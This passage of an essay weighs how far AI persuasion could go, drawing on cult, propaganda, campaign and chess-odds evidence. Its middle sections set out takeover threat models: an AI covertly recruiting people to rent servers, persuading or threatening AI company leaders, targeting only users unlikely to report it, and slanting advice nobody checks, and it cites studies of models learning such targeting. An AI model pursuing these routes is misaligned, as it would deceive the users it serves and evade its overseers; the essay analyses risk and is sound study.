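| Social anchoring | Agreeing would cost the listener friends and standing | Persuade the friends as well, or provide new ones |
| Limited attention | Most people never meet the message or soon stop reading | Reach people through something they already use every day |
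| A narrow channel | Text alone can't hug anyone or hand over money, and the listener can close the window | Gain a voice, a budget or human helpers |

A toy model shows how such limits produce a ceiling. Suppose a listener's opinion is 50 points away from the persuader's, and the listener trusts the persuader enough to close at most a fifth of that gap. If *q* is the quality of the case on a scale from 0 to 1, then

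shift = 50 × 0.2 × *q*.

Improving the case from 0.8 to a perfect 1 raises the shift from 8 points to 10, and more intelligence cannot raise it further. If the persuader increased the listener's trust to 0.6, the same perfect case would move the listener 30 points. Sceptics and believers therefore disagree largely about whether intelligence can also increase the other factors, such as trust.

Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, thinks attention is harder to get than agreement. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says shifting a view someone already holds is harder still. A forum writer illustrates the narrow channel with an example: his mother can get him to send her flowers on Mother's Day, and a chatbot can't. He can close his laptop if the chatbot nags him, but if he ignores his mother, she will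 be sad the next time he sees her.

### How other people hold a belief in place

Social anchoring can happen even within a couple. Wiblin and his wife had both given up reading the news, and Caplan compared this to a couple leaving a church together. If only one of them leaves, he said, the difference strains the relationship even when they don't quarrel about it.

A woman who teaches Sunday school in a small, strict church, to which her husband and employer also belong, might be shown good evidence that the church's founder forged an important document. If she accepts it, she may lose most of her friends and perhaps her job. She will have to admit that she has been teaching children something false, which will damage her standing even with people who forgive her. She will also have to reconsider everything she believed on the founder's word, including what became of her father when he died.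 Rejecting the evidence would do her almost no harm, since the document is a century old and no practical decision depends on it.

She has more reason than an outsider to look for a flaw in the evidence. She will probably also ask people she trusts about it, and they have the same reasons to find one. The person who showed her the evidence talks to her for an hour, but the church can influence her for the rest of the week.

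The same ties can also make a group collapse suddenly. Suppose ten friends all privately doubt their church, and each would leave if at least three of the others had already gone. A persuader who wins over each of them separately gets nobody to leave. If four of them agree to leave together, the other six follow. An AI that could talk to all ten at once might be able to arrange this, whereas a human persuader would struggle to get even one of them to agree to leave.

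The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that even strangers can affect what people say. He asked students to pick which of three lines matched another in length, a task that people working alone got wrong less than 1% of the time. Each student sat in a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The students went along with the group in about 37% of these rounds, and roughly a quarter of them never did. If just one actor gave the right answer, conformity fell to about a quarter of its previous level. It also fell when students could write their answers privately, so many of those who went along with the group probably still believed their own eyes.

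Asch's results support both sides. Strangers with no power over the participants sometimes got them to deny what they could plainly see, and friends can presumably apply more pressure. But participants gave the right answer most of the time, and a single ally was usually enough to stop them conforming. A lone persuader who contradicts your friends can act as that ally, while one who runs fifty convincing accounts can act as the unanimous group.

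Religious conversion offers evidence about much larger changes of belief. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small, early American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church in the San Francisco area. The members gave talks and sought publicity, but strangers who only heard the message rarely joined. Most people who joined had first become close to a member and had few strong ties to outsiders who might have objected. Some grew fond of the members well before they accepted the doctrine.

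Stark and William Bainbridge later reported figures from Mormon missionaries in Washington State. About one in a thousand approaches at strangers' doors led to a conversion, compared with about half of first meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. People who met missionaries in those homes were already more interested than the average stranger, so friendship can't explain the whole 500-fold difference. Even so, it is hard to believe that more eloquent missionaries could have closed the gap at the door.

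A sceptic would conclude that persuasion depends more on relationships than on arguments. But persuaders can form relationships. The Unification Church did so deliberately by surrounding newcomers with warmth, and an AI could try to befriend anyone willing to talk to it. Still, friendship takes time, and someone with a full life may have little use for another friend.

### Brainwashing, cults and hypnosis

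If people had ever found a reliable way to control minds, the prison camps of the Korean War would be a good place to look for it. Many people explained what happened to prisoners there as "brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter introduced to American readers in 1950, translating a Chinese phrase. The Chinese captors controlled food, medicine, letters and company. They separated officers from their men, encouraged informers and held compulsory lectures, sometimes for months. About 4,400 captured Americans survived to the end of the war, and 21 of them, about one in 200, refused to go home. Most of the 21 eventually returned to the West. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, found a good deal of collaboration but very little lasting conversion.

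The captors did coerce dozens of American airmen into signing false confessions to germ warfare, which the men withdrew once they were free. The coercion changed what the men said much more than what they believed.

A defender of strong persuasion can point out that the captors had clumsy materials and often poor English. On the other side, roughly two thirds of the about 21,000 Chinese soldiers in United Nations camps refused to go back to China, more than a hundred times the number of prisoners who refused to go home from the captors' camps. Many of the Chinese soldiers had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists took power, so the anti-communist message suited what they already believed. Anti-communist prisoners also enforced it by beating and threatening those who wanted to return.

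In the 1970s many parents feared that the Unification Church was brainwashing their children. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker checked this by following more than a thousand people who had gone to the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% didn't join. Most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than one guest in twenty stayed. The rate would have been far lower among people picked at random, because these guests were already interested enough to spend a weekend with the church.

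Barker's figures are strong evidence against a technique that works on anyone. They are weaker evidence about the limits of persuasion, because the church gave much the same lectures to every guest and soon lost touch with those who went home. An AI could vary its approach and keep in contact for years. The guests who stayed also changed their lives completely. Many gave up their careers, and some married partners Moon had chosen for them.

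Some groups have even led members to take their own lives. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana. Force explains much of what happened there, since armed guards surrounded the members and about a third of the dead were children. It explains very little about Heaven's Gate, an American group whose 39 remaining members took their own lives in 1997. Many of them had belonged for about twenty years, and most of the group's early followers had left long before. People can therefore come to do what Caplan said ten words could never make him do, but in this case it took a closed community, many years and the departure of almost everyone who was unwilling.

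A 2019 review of 85 controlled experiments found that hypnotic suggestion reduced pain by 42% in highly suggestible people and 29% in moderately suggestible people, with little benefit for the rest. But a 1965 experiment by Martin Orne and Frederick Evans found no evidence that hypnosis can make people act against their will. They asked six hypnotised volunteers to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their fingers and throw acid at an assistant, having secretly made all three tasks safe. Five of the six did everything, but so did all six people in another group who were only pretending to be hypnotised. The volunteers presumably assumed that no university would let anyone get hurt.

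The experiment is evidence against any special power of hypnosis, but it shows that ordinary people will do alarming things for someone they trust. Stanley Milgram had found the same at Yale a few years earlier. An experimenter told 40 men to give another man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and urged them on with up to four scripted sentences if they hesitated. Twenty-six went to the highest setting. Between the early 1990s and 2004, callers posing as police officers persuaded managers at dozens of American restaurants and shops, using only the telephone, to strip-search their own employees.

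These cases are the strongest evidence that a persuader can do harm through a narrow channel. They also suggest that the power came from borrowed authority. Milgram used a university's and the callers used that of the police, and the people who obeyed thought they were doing their duty. Nobody knows how many managers hung up. An AI could impersonate an authority at least as well as a hoax caller, but cleverer wording might not add much once someone believes that the police are on the line.

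### Election campaigns and propaganda

Political campaigns allow a cleaner test, because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 such field experiments on door-knocking, phone calls and letters in American campaigns. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Contact could persuade people months before the election, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Contact also worked in primaries and referendums, where voters can't simply follow their party.

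A general election may be among the hardest cases for persuasion. Most voters already know which party they prefer, their friends often prefer it too, and a rival campaign answers every message. Even so, professional persuaders with large budgets had a strong incentive to find something that worked.

The same two researchers also found a method that worked on a different question. Canvassers in Miami had a friendly conversation of about ten minutes with each voter about transgender people, and asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Among 501 voters, prejudice fell, and it was still lower than in a comparison group three months later. Ordinary campaigning had therefore not reached the limit of what a ten-minute conversation can achieve, at least on questions where party loyalty matters less. A more intelligent persuader might find other methods that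 campaigns have missed.

For now, the difficulty of reaching voters reduces AI's advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of getting their attention, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of generative AI in the 2024 elections, concludes that people have overestimated its influence, because voters' social and personal circumstances matter more than AI-generated content.

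Nazi radio propaganda worked best where listeners already half agreed with it, even though the state had a monopoly of the airwaves and allowed nobody to answer. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared German districts with better and worse radio reception. After Hitler took power, radio made people more likely to denounce Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism. It had the opposite effect in places with little such history, where the propaganda seems to have put people off.

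Children were easier to change. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found in surveys from 1996 and 2006 that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Half a century after the regime fell, the share with extreme views was two to three times as high among them as in the whole population. The effect was again strongest where antisemitism had been common before the Nazis. This is the clearest evidence in this record that persuasion can deeply and lastingly change the views of a whole generation, but the regime controlled their schools and youth groups for up to twelve years and punished dissent.

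Social ties didn't reliably protect German adults either. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) counted the clubs in 229 German towns, from choirs to bowling clubs, and found that people joined the Nazi party faster in towns with more clubs. A club could presumably hold its members to their old opinions until a few respected members joined the party, and then help recruit the rest.

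## The view that a modest advantage would be enough

People who hold the third view accept that persuasion may level off far below mind control, but they don't think this makes anyone safe. A persuader only slightly better than the best humans could choose whom to approach, try very often, and use the power those people already have. If a few respected members can bring a whole club into a political party, for example, the persuader only has to convince those few.

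The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument between its author and a friend, who thought society would resist an AI that tried to gain power by persuading people. The author answered that humans have taken over whole nations, so a superintelligent AI could do it too by backing many people to act on its behalf and dropping those who failed. The author expects an AI to find much quicker ways to gain power, and offers this one as a minimum.

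The author argues that dictators have had enough power to get weapons and factories built, and in Stalin's case the atomic bomb, even though they had to bargain with generals and officials. Modern surveillance might also help a future dictator check that subordinates obey. A proxy would need persuasion only to win enough followers, and could then use money, police and soldiers on everyone else, as Hitler did.

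A modest advantage could lead to large effects by at least five routes, and different ceilings would block them.

| Route | What it requires | Ceiling that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing receptive targets | Susceptible people whom the persuader can find and who can do something useful | A limit on single conversations so low that it holds even for the most receptive people |
| Reaching a few decisive people | Access to them, and few checks on what they can order | A limit on how far months of contact can move those particular people |
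| Holding many conversations at once | The attention of a large audience, and a decision close enough to tip | A limit on influence over the whole society |
| Earning deference through useful advice | Regular use, and questions on which users can't check the answers | A limit on how much trust can build up |
| Shifting values slowly | Years of contact that push in one direction | A limit on accumulated change in each person, or on change across society |

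### Trying until someone agrees

Suppose an AI wants someone to rent servers for it in secret, and each person it approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing. The chance that 300 independent approaches all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the AI has about a 95% chance of at least one success. If it were twice as persuasive, with a 2% chance per person, it would need only 149 approaches for the same result. A persuader that can make enough attempts may therefore not need superhuman skill.

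The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI's story would convince nobody and a 10% chance that it would convince one person in ten. Each attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 300 is now only about 10%, because repeating a story that convinces nobody doesn't help.

Some targets may also report the AI. If each refusal carries a 2% chance of a report that ends the whole campaign, the AI's chance of succeeding before it is stopped drops to about 34%. A shared warning that only makes people more careful would reduce the AI's chances less. If the warning came after 50 approaches and cut the chance of agreement from 1% to 0.1%, the AI would still succeed about 53% of the time.

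Real warnings seem to help somewhat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, by an estimated 2 points or more on each of 60 political issues. The researchers had picked issues on which AI had earlier moved people by 10 to 21 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that briefly teaching people about AI also gives some protection. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable benefit from a warning when an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories still fell by about 9 points, though the experiment couldn't rule out that the warning reduced the AI's effect by a few points. These effects all look much weaker than the tenfold cut in the example. People might take a warning more seriously if it concerned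 a secret request for servers.

An AI could also avoid reports by misbehaving only with people who are unlikely to complain. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes language models that learned to do this when trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom approved of answers they should have rejected. Even when only 2% of users were like this, a model learned, without being told to look for vulnerable people, to recognise them from cues in the conversation and give harmful answers only to them. Since the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how well such targeting would work on humans.

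The people who are easiest to persuade may be of little use. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that those most vulnerable to current AIs are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect more people. One commenter imagined a likeable AI that won the loyalty of five capable people with different skills, who could work together because they all trusted it. The commenter added that the engineers and security experts it would most need seem surprisingly resistant to growing attached to chatbots. If only one in a hundred of those who agreed could do the job, the chance of a useful success in 300 approaches would be about 3%. The AI would need about 30,000 approaches to get back to 95%, and any of them could lead somebody to raise the alarm.

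### Persuading the people in charge

According to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the heads of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets for a persuasive AI. People who rise to these jobs tend to expect AI to turn out well, and most people are biased towards things they helped to create. Their companies' models talk to nearly a billion people and write code that runs almost everywhere. An AI that controlled such a company through its leader could start persuading the users or spread spyware in the code.

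The AI can't rely on having many people to try here. If there are ten such leaders and it has a 1% chance of persuading each, it has only about a 10% chance of persuading at least one. It would have to be much more persuasive with each leader, so a ceiling on persuasive ability matters more on this route than when the AI can choose among thousands of strangers. But a leader who consults the company's AI every day gives it far more time than any lobbyist gets.

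The leader would then need other people to go along with the orders. Engineers might ask why the company was shipping strange code, and directors can dismiss a chief executive. The AI would have to persuade them too, or hide its actions from them. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that AIs might also threaten political leaders and chief executives. A limit on persuasion wouldn't prevent such threats, because they are a form of coercion.

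### Moving a majority

An AI with ordinary human skills could still have an enormous advantage in numbers. Cold Takes estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is rough and assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036. Even if each copy were no more persuasive than an average canvasser, together they could hold more conversations than any human campaign, provided people were willing to talk to them.

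*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) models what cheaper persuasion would be worth to a ruling group. The group needs the support of half the public to enact a policy, and each extra point of support costs more than the last. Support beyond half gains it nothing, so it pays for persuasion only when the shortfall is small enough. If the policy is worth 1 unit to the group and moving opinion by *x* points costs *x*²/25, the group will pay to move opinion by at most 5 points. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the cost is *x*²/100 and the limit rises to 10 points. The group would then pay to win half the public over to a policy that starts with 42% support, which previously would have cost more than the policy was worth.

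The group may also want a different policy later. In Kunievsky's model, this gives it a reason to keep the public almost evenly divided, because a small shift in opinion can then change which side has the majority. The model assumes that anyone can change public opinion if they spend enough. Election campaigns have a poor record of doing so, which makes the assumption doubtful, at least for votes between familiar parties.

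### Advice that people stop checking

For a year, an assistant might give a woman train times, recipes and tax rules that she can check and that turn out to be correct. She may then follow its advice on a pension or a political candidate, which she can't easily check.

*Risks from AI persuasion* describes a moderately persuasive assistant of this kind. About half of its users would expect better answers from it than from their friends, and would let it decide much of what news they saw. Its influence would last as long as people trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off, so the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would matter much less. The essay gives a 30% chance that such an assistant becomes possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, with the caveat that the number is largely made up.

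An adviser can steer people without seeming unhelpful. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise choose the inferior option (odds of 1 to 4), a fivefold increase in the odds raises that share to 56%, and an eightfold increase raises it to 67%. The experiment covered particular choices and did not test the effect of trust built up over years, which might make people either more compliant or better at spotting bad advice.

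A low limit on how far arguments can persuade people wouldn't block this route, because the user has stopped weighing arguments, but a second opinion might. An assistant caught giving slanted advice could quickly lose trust that took much longer to earn, so its best strategy would be to slant only advice that nobody was likely to check.

### Changing what people want

If adults proved hard to persuade, an AI could try to influence children instead, as religions have long done. The lasting antisemitism of Germans who grew up under the Nazis suggests that childhood indoctrination can have durable effects. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises the possibility that AI could make people much less likely to leave an ideology and much more likely to pass it on intact. Small differences in how many children keep their parents' ideology would compound over generations. If 80% keep it in each generation,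 about half of the founders' great-grandchildren will hold it, compared with 86% if the rate is 95%.

Parents who feared manipulation by somebody else's AI might let their children see only material that matched the parents' beliefs. The essay warns that, in the extreme case, society could break up into isolated groups that can't cooperate, or settle into a stable dictatorship. But it rates the whole danger from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the danger from AI systems that pursue power against our wishes.

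Gradual change of this kind is hard to resist because people who have acquired new values don't usually want the old ones back. It is also hard to identify, because children have always grown up to disagree with their parents, often for good reasons, and nobody could easily tell how much of a new disagreement came from an AI. But to cause it, the AI would have to keep pushing in the same direction for years while parents, friends and other AIs pushed in different ones.

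### Would anyone stop it?

The friend in San Francisco compared power to an efficient market, in which skilled traders quickly take any easy profit. Politicians, parties and lobbyists already work hard to gain power, so a slightly better persuader might find few opportunities they had missed. The author replied that this market has often failed in troubled times. Revolutions are common, and many dictators have kept power for life. AI could itself cause such times, for example by putting many people out of work.

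A related point in Cold Takes is that civil wars and revolutions usually give some warning, but people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. These replies show that resistance sometimes fails, but not that a slightly better persuader could make it fail at will. Resistance also depends on what people can see, and an adviser that slants one answer in a thousand gives them almost nothing to notice, unlike a campaign to install a dictator.

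Rival persuaders could also cancel one another out. If one side's AI moves listeners by 11 points and the other side's moves them 10 points the other way, a 10% advantage produces a net shift of 1 point. A commenter on the post expected AI to bring many more people into the contest for power and so spread power more evenly. Another replied that whoever owned the most expensive machines might end up with nearly all the power.

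Kunievsky also models two opposed groups that take turns in power. Each has a reason to push opinion so far in its own direction that the other can't afford to reverse it. Rivalry can therefore leave the public more united than before, and its opinion may have shifted. Cold Takes argues that a balance between rival AIs wouldn't protect humans if the AIs cooperated against them, but it assumes this cooperation for the sake of argument.

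Another commenter asked what an AI would do with its new power if it couldn't run a civilisation without people. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could do the work, and then take over. How long this would take is very uncertain. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks AI could keep itself going without human labour within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years and has a median estimate of fifty.

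As long as an AI depends on human labour, people could refuse to work for it. This limits what it could do to them, since it would need them alive and reasonably cooperative. But the AI would also have more to gain from persuading people than one with an army of robots. Human dictators have always depended on other people's labour too.

### Who would gain

Persuasive AI could serve people's aims rather than its own. Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI able to out-persuade experts could increase the influence of those who are already powerful. Large companies, political campaigns and governments could afford the best systems and use them in place of professional persuaders. Even if everyone had equal access, the firms that build the systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for.

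The same researchers say that the effect could also go the other way. Small charities and local activists could get skilled advocacy that they could never afford from people; the canvassers in the fundraising experiment earned £140 an hour. Listeners might also be better informed, because AI seems to persuade largely by supplying more information. That depends on whether people can absorb so much information and whether it is accurate, and accuracy varied widely between models. AI advocacy should be compared with what people hear now, since much human advocacy is misleading too.

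Clark thinks society will have to choose who gets these abilities. If the market decides, advertising may become far more effective, and if only governments have them, authoritarian rulers could use them to stay in power. Cheap access would probably equalise skill more than reach. A small charity with a brilliant AI fundraiser would still have to get people to talk to it, and a national campaign could buy much more of their attention. The suppliers' influence would be harder to see. If a firm's model argued slightly less well for one side, somebody would have to compare thousands of conversations to find out.

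## Whether persuasion resembles chess and Go

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go (Thompson, Ge and Manso, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, 2022). In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and programs have pulled further ahead of humans since. Professional Go players used to guess that they would need a head start of about three stones against a perfect player. One forum commenter estimates that KataGo, a free and still imperfect program, can already give the best professionals three or four stones when running on a home computer.

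People had studied chess and Go for centuries, yet the best players were still well short of the limit of possible skill. If the same is true of persuasion, a machine could go far beyond the best human persuaders. But persuading someone differs from beating them at a board game in several ways that affect how much skill helps.

### Ratings and results

Chess players measure skill with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

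*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The second 400 points add only 0.08, and another 400 would add less than 0.01.

A rating can therefore keep climbing after results against a particular opponent have almost stopped changing. In July 2021 the best chess engine, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached (Magnus Carlsen's 2882). By the formula, Stockfish would score 0.979 against Carlsen at his best. Thompson and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in computing power has been associated with a gain of about 242 points in chess and 246 in Go. An engine 242 points stronger than Stockfish would beat it decisively, scoring 0.80, but would score 0.995 against Carlsen, only slightly more than Stockfish would.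 These figures are rough because modern engines get their ratings mainly by playing one another.

Something similar could happen with persuaders. Suppose one system moves every listener by 10 points and another moves every listener by 10.5. If judges could measure the shifts exactly, the second would win every contest and its rating would rise without limit, even though it moves listeners only half a point further. A company competing for customers might care a lot about winning such contests, but concern about mind control should rest on how far listeners move.

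The choice of scale also affects predictions about who will have the most persuasive systems. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on a scale with a maximum, cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones, because the expensive ones approach the maximum. On many scales without a maximum, the developers who spend the most stay ahead. The paper lists rhetorical persuasiveness as an ability that could belong on either kind of scale, depending on what we want to measure.

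### How far the machines can climb

Chess programs improved by about 38 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019, while the computing power they used grew roughly a hundred-million-fold. They needed so much because the number of positions to examine multiplies with each turn they look ahead. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) attributes the steady rise in ratings to computers growing exponentially more powerful while each further turn of foresight required exponentially more computation. Better methods helped as well. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program running on a home computer from 1994 would have matched Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue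 beat in 1997.

Skill has a limit even in games. A careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts is also a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody has solved chess, but researchers have solved endgames with only a few pieces. *Road to Perfection* (2021) compares an engine with perfect play, using a database that lists every winning, drawing and losing move in these endgames.

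*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) notes that draws dominate top-level chess, which is another sign that a limit may be near. If an engine drew 95 games out of 100 against a perfect player and lost the other five, its rating would be about 17 points below the perfect player's. Nobody knows how close today's engines are to perfect play. The Spectator Australia describes a position that Stockfish rated an almost certain win for White, although a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero, had found a resource that Stockfish missed.

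### Why small errors add up

A game of chess gives the weaker player dozens of chances to make a decisive error. If a player has a 3% chance of making one on each move, the chance of avoiding one is about 30% over 40 moves (0.97⁴⁰) and about 83% over six moves (0.97⁶). If the player improves and the error rate falls to 1% per move, those chances rise to about 67% and 94%. The improvement adds 37 percentage points over 40 moves but only 11 over six.

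Most conversations are closer to the six-move game, and they differ from chess and Go in other ways too.

| Feature | Chess and Go | A single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Dozens or hundreds of moves | Often fewer than a dozen exchanges |
| Duty to act | Chess players must move even if every move hurts them | The listener can say nothing, put off deciding or leave |
| Feedback | The result is exact and comes when the game ends | People may agree politely and change nothing, or change their minds weeks later |
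| Practice | A program can play millions of games against itself | Each trial takes up a real person's time |
| Simulation | The rules are enough to make a perfect copy of the game | Any model of the listener is partly wrong |
| Aims | One side's gain is the other's loss | The listener may want the same thing as the persuader |

A chess player in *zugzwang* would be safe if they could pass, but they have to move and so lose. Persuasion rarely puts a listener in that position, because the listener can nearly always decline to engage. In Yudkowsky's role-plays, however, the gatekeeper had to keep talking for two hours and so could not end the conversation early, as most listeners can.

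The amount of practice available may be an even bigger difference between persuasion and these games. According to Joshi, the program AlphaZero trained on 44 million games against itself, each with a definite result. A developer who wanted as many practice conversations would need tens of millions of people, real or simulated. A system that trained on simulated people might learn to exploit weaknesses that real people don't have.

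Unlike in chess or Go, the other person need not be an opponent. If you want the answer to a sum, a patient ten-year-old can persuade you of it, and a superintelligence could do no better. You would also refuse to do some things no matter who asked. More skill at persuasion matters only in the cases between these extremes, and much of the dispute is about how many such cases there are.

### The ceiling of a task

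A domain's intrinsic skill ceiling is the level beyond which more skill stops improving results. The forum sceptic who doubted that history offers any clear case of extraordinary political talent used this idea to argue against superhuman persuasion. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling. Medicine and law have fairly high ones, and in chess and mathematics a tiny group dominates everyone else. Getting rich is a mixed case, because founding a hugely successful company takes both great skill and great luck.

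The sceptic thinks high ceilings are rare and occur mostly where the rules are clear, success is easy to measure and chance plays little part. Persuasion meets none of these conditions, and people also resist persuaders they see as hostile. The sceptic compares persuasion most closely to political forecasting, where many supposed experts do badly and even the best forecasters have an advantage only over fairly short periods.

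Chance is a weaker objection when a persuader gets many attempts. If a card player wins 52% of hands, nobody could tell this player from a beginner after one hand, but over 1,000 hands the player will win the majority about nine times out of ten. Chance keeps the ceiling low mainly when a persuader gets only a few attempts, or when earlier failures make later attempts less likely to succeed.

Another participant agreed with the sceptic about messages sent to a whole population but disagreed about persuading individuals. A persuader can tailor a mass message only to a few broad facts about the public, but can tailor a conversation to everything they know about one person. The participant thought significantly superhuman persuasion of individuals might be possible within five years.

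This participant also thought a persuader could exploit people's inconsistent preferences. Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa and a third to swap cocoa for tea could keep paying for the same swaps until they ran out of money. Most people would notice after a round or two. A subtler inconsistency might be more useful to a persuader, as a blind spot is to a chess player's opponent, but its existence doesn't show that anyone could use it to make a person believe whatever they chose.

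### A superhuman player with half its pieces

The forum writer who set out the five levels of persuasion also used chess to argue that intelligence can't make up for every disadvantage. The writer claimed that a far superhuman engine with only half its pieces would lose to a mediocre human, and that an AI limited to 500 words would similarly struggle to talk a mediocre person into murder.

The chess claim is easy to test, because strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish. titotal's rating was about 1100, well below that of an average club player. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it was missing only a rook, titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. The blogger concluded that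 a large enough advantage in resources can beat any advantage in skill.

Stockfish is a poor test of this, though, because it looks for the moves that would work best against an excellent opponent, and a side without its queen has already lost to such an opponent. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero have trained versions of their engine to play at a disadvantage. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, written by one of the volunteers, reports that they now generate more than 400,000 games in which the handicapped engine plays against a network that imitates human moves.

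Joshi shows how much a realistic model of the opponent matters. He tested a chess engine that played without its queen against a fixed opponent. With an ordinary search, the engine won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800 positions, but only 25% at 20,000. The deeper search chose moves to counter better replies than a weaker opponent would find. Joshi then changed the method so that it still allowed for imperfect replies however long the search ran, and the engine won 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three search sizes. Similarly, a persuader who misjudges the listener might do worse by thinking harder.

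The specially trained engines have done far better against strong humans than Stockfish did against titotal. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and from Larry Kaufman's forum post in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Kaufman is a grandmaster who helps tune the engines.

| What the engine gave up | Human side | Time for each human player | Score, engine first |
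|---|---|---|---|
| Its queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players | 3 minutes plus 1 second per move | 14–20 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 22–9 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, another of the best fast players | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 9.5–4.5 |
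| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |

Xiong was the only person to beat the engine overall in the queen-for-knight challenge. Two other grandmasters and nine International Masters, who hold the next title down, failed at the same time limit. The engine often won by keeping the position blocked and complicated until its opponent made a mistake. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, and a player with a 3% chance of a decisive error per move would get through 70 moves without one only about 12% of the time. In the slow games in Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess website Lichess, and some players lost despite scoring over 90%.

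More time to think helps the human considerably. The Leela Chess Zero team estimates that, at rook odds, strong humans play about 600 rating points better in a slow game than in a three-minute one. At knight odds, Nakamura lost heavily in blitz, but the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading a slow match 4–3 with one game left, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Someone who sleeps on a decision before replying to a persuader gets a similar benefit.

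The forum writer's claim seems roughly right for a handicap of half the pieces. A queen and two rooks make up about half the value of a full set, and Kaufman (2024), in *LeelaPieceOdds*, suggests that players rated below 1500 may need a handicap that large to win, though he says there is almost no data on such games. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a near-beginner who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games reports beating the engine, after several attempts, when it played without bishops or knights. But the claim would be badly wrong for a handicap of a quarter of the pieces. A queen is worth slightly less than a quarter of the set's value, and the Leela team says a human needs nearly International Master strength to break even in blitz against the engine without its queen.

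The near-beginner said large handicaps are so hard to overcome because an engine with few pieces left has few possible moves, and a careful human can check that none of them does any harm. A text channel doesn't limit a persuader in quite this way, since nobody could check every possible short message in advance.

Online results may also make the engine look better than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to harder handicaps, while those who keep losing retry the same one. Many players also copy the engine's fast pace and play worse than usual. The Jerusalem tournament avoided some of these problems by offering prize money and giving players plenty of time.

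Skill can make up for a worse chess position than people once thought. For decades, almost everyone assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game. People who feel safe from a text-only AI could be making a similar mistake. But nobody knows how to measure a disadvantage in conversation the way chess players count pieces, so we can't use the chess results to estimate how large the AI's handicap is.

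A head start also does little for people who don't know how to use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of International Master strength and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Similarly, a listener's main advantages are being able to leave, wait and ask a friend, which help little if the listener never thinks to use them.

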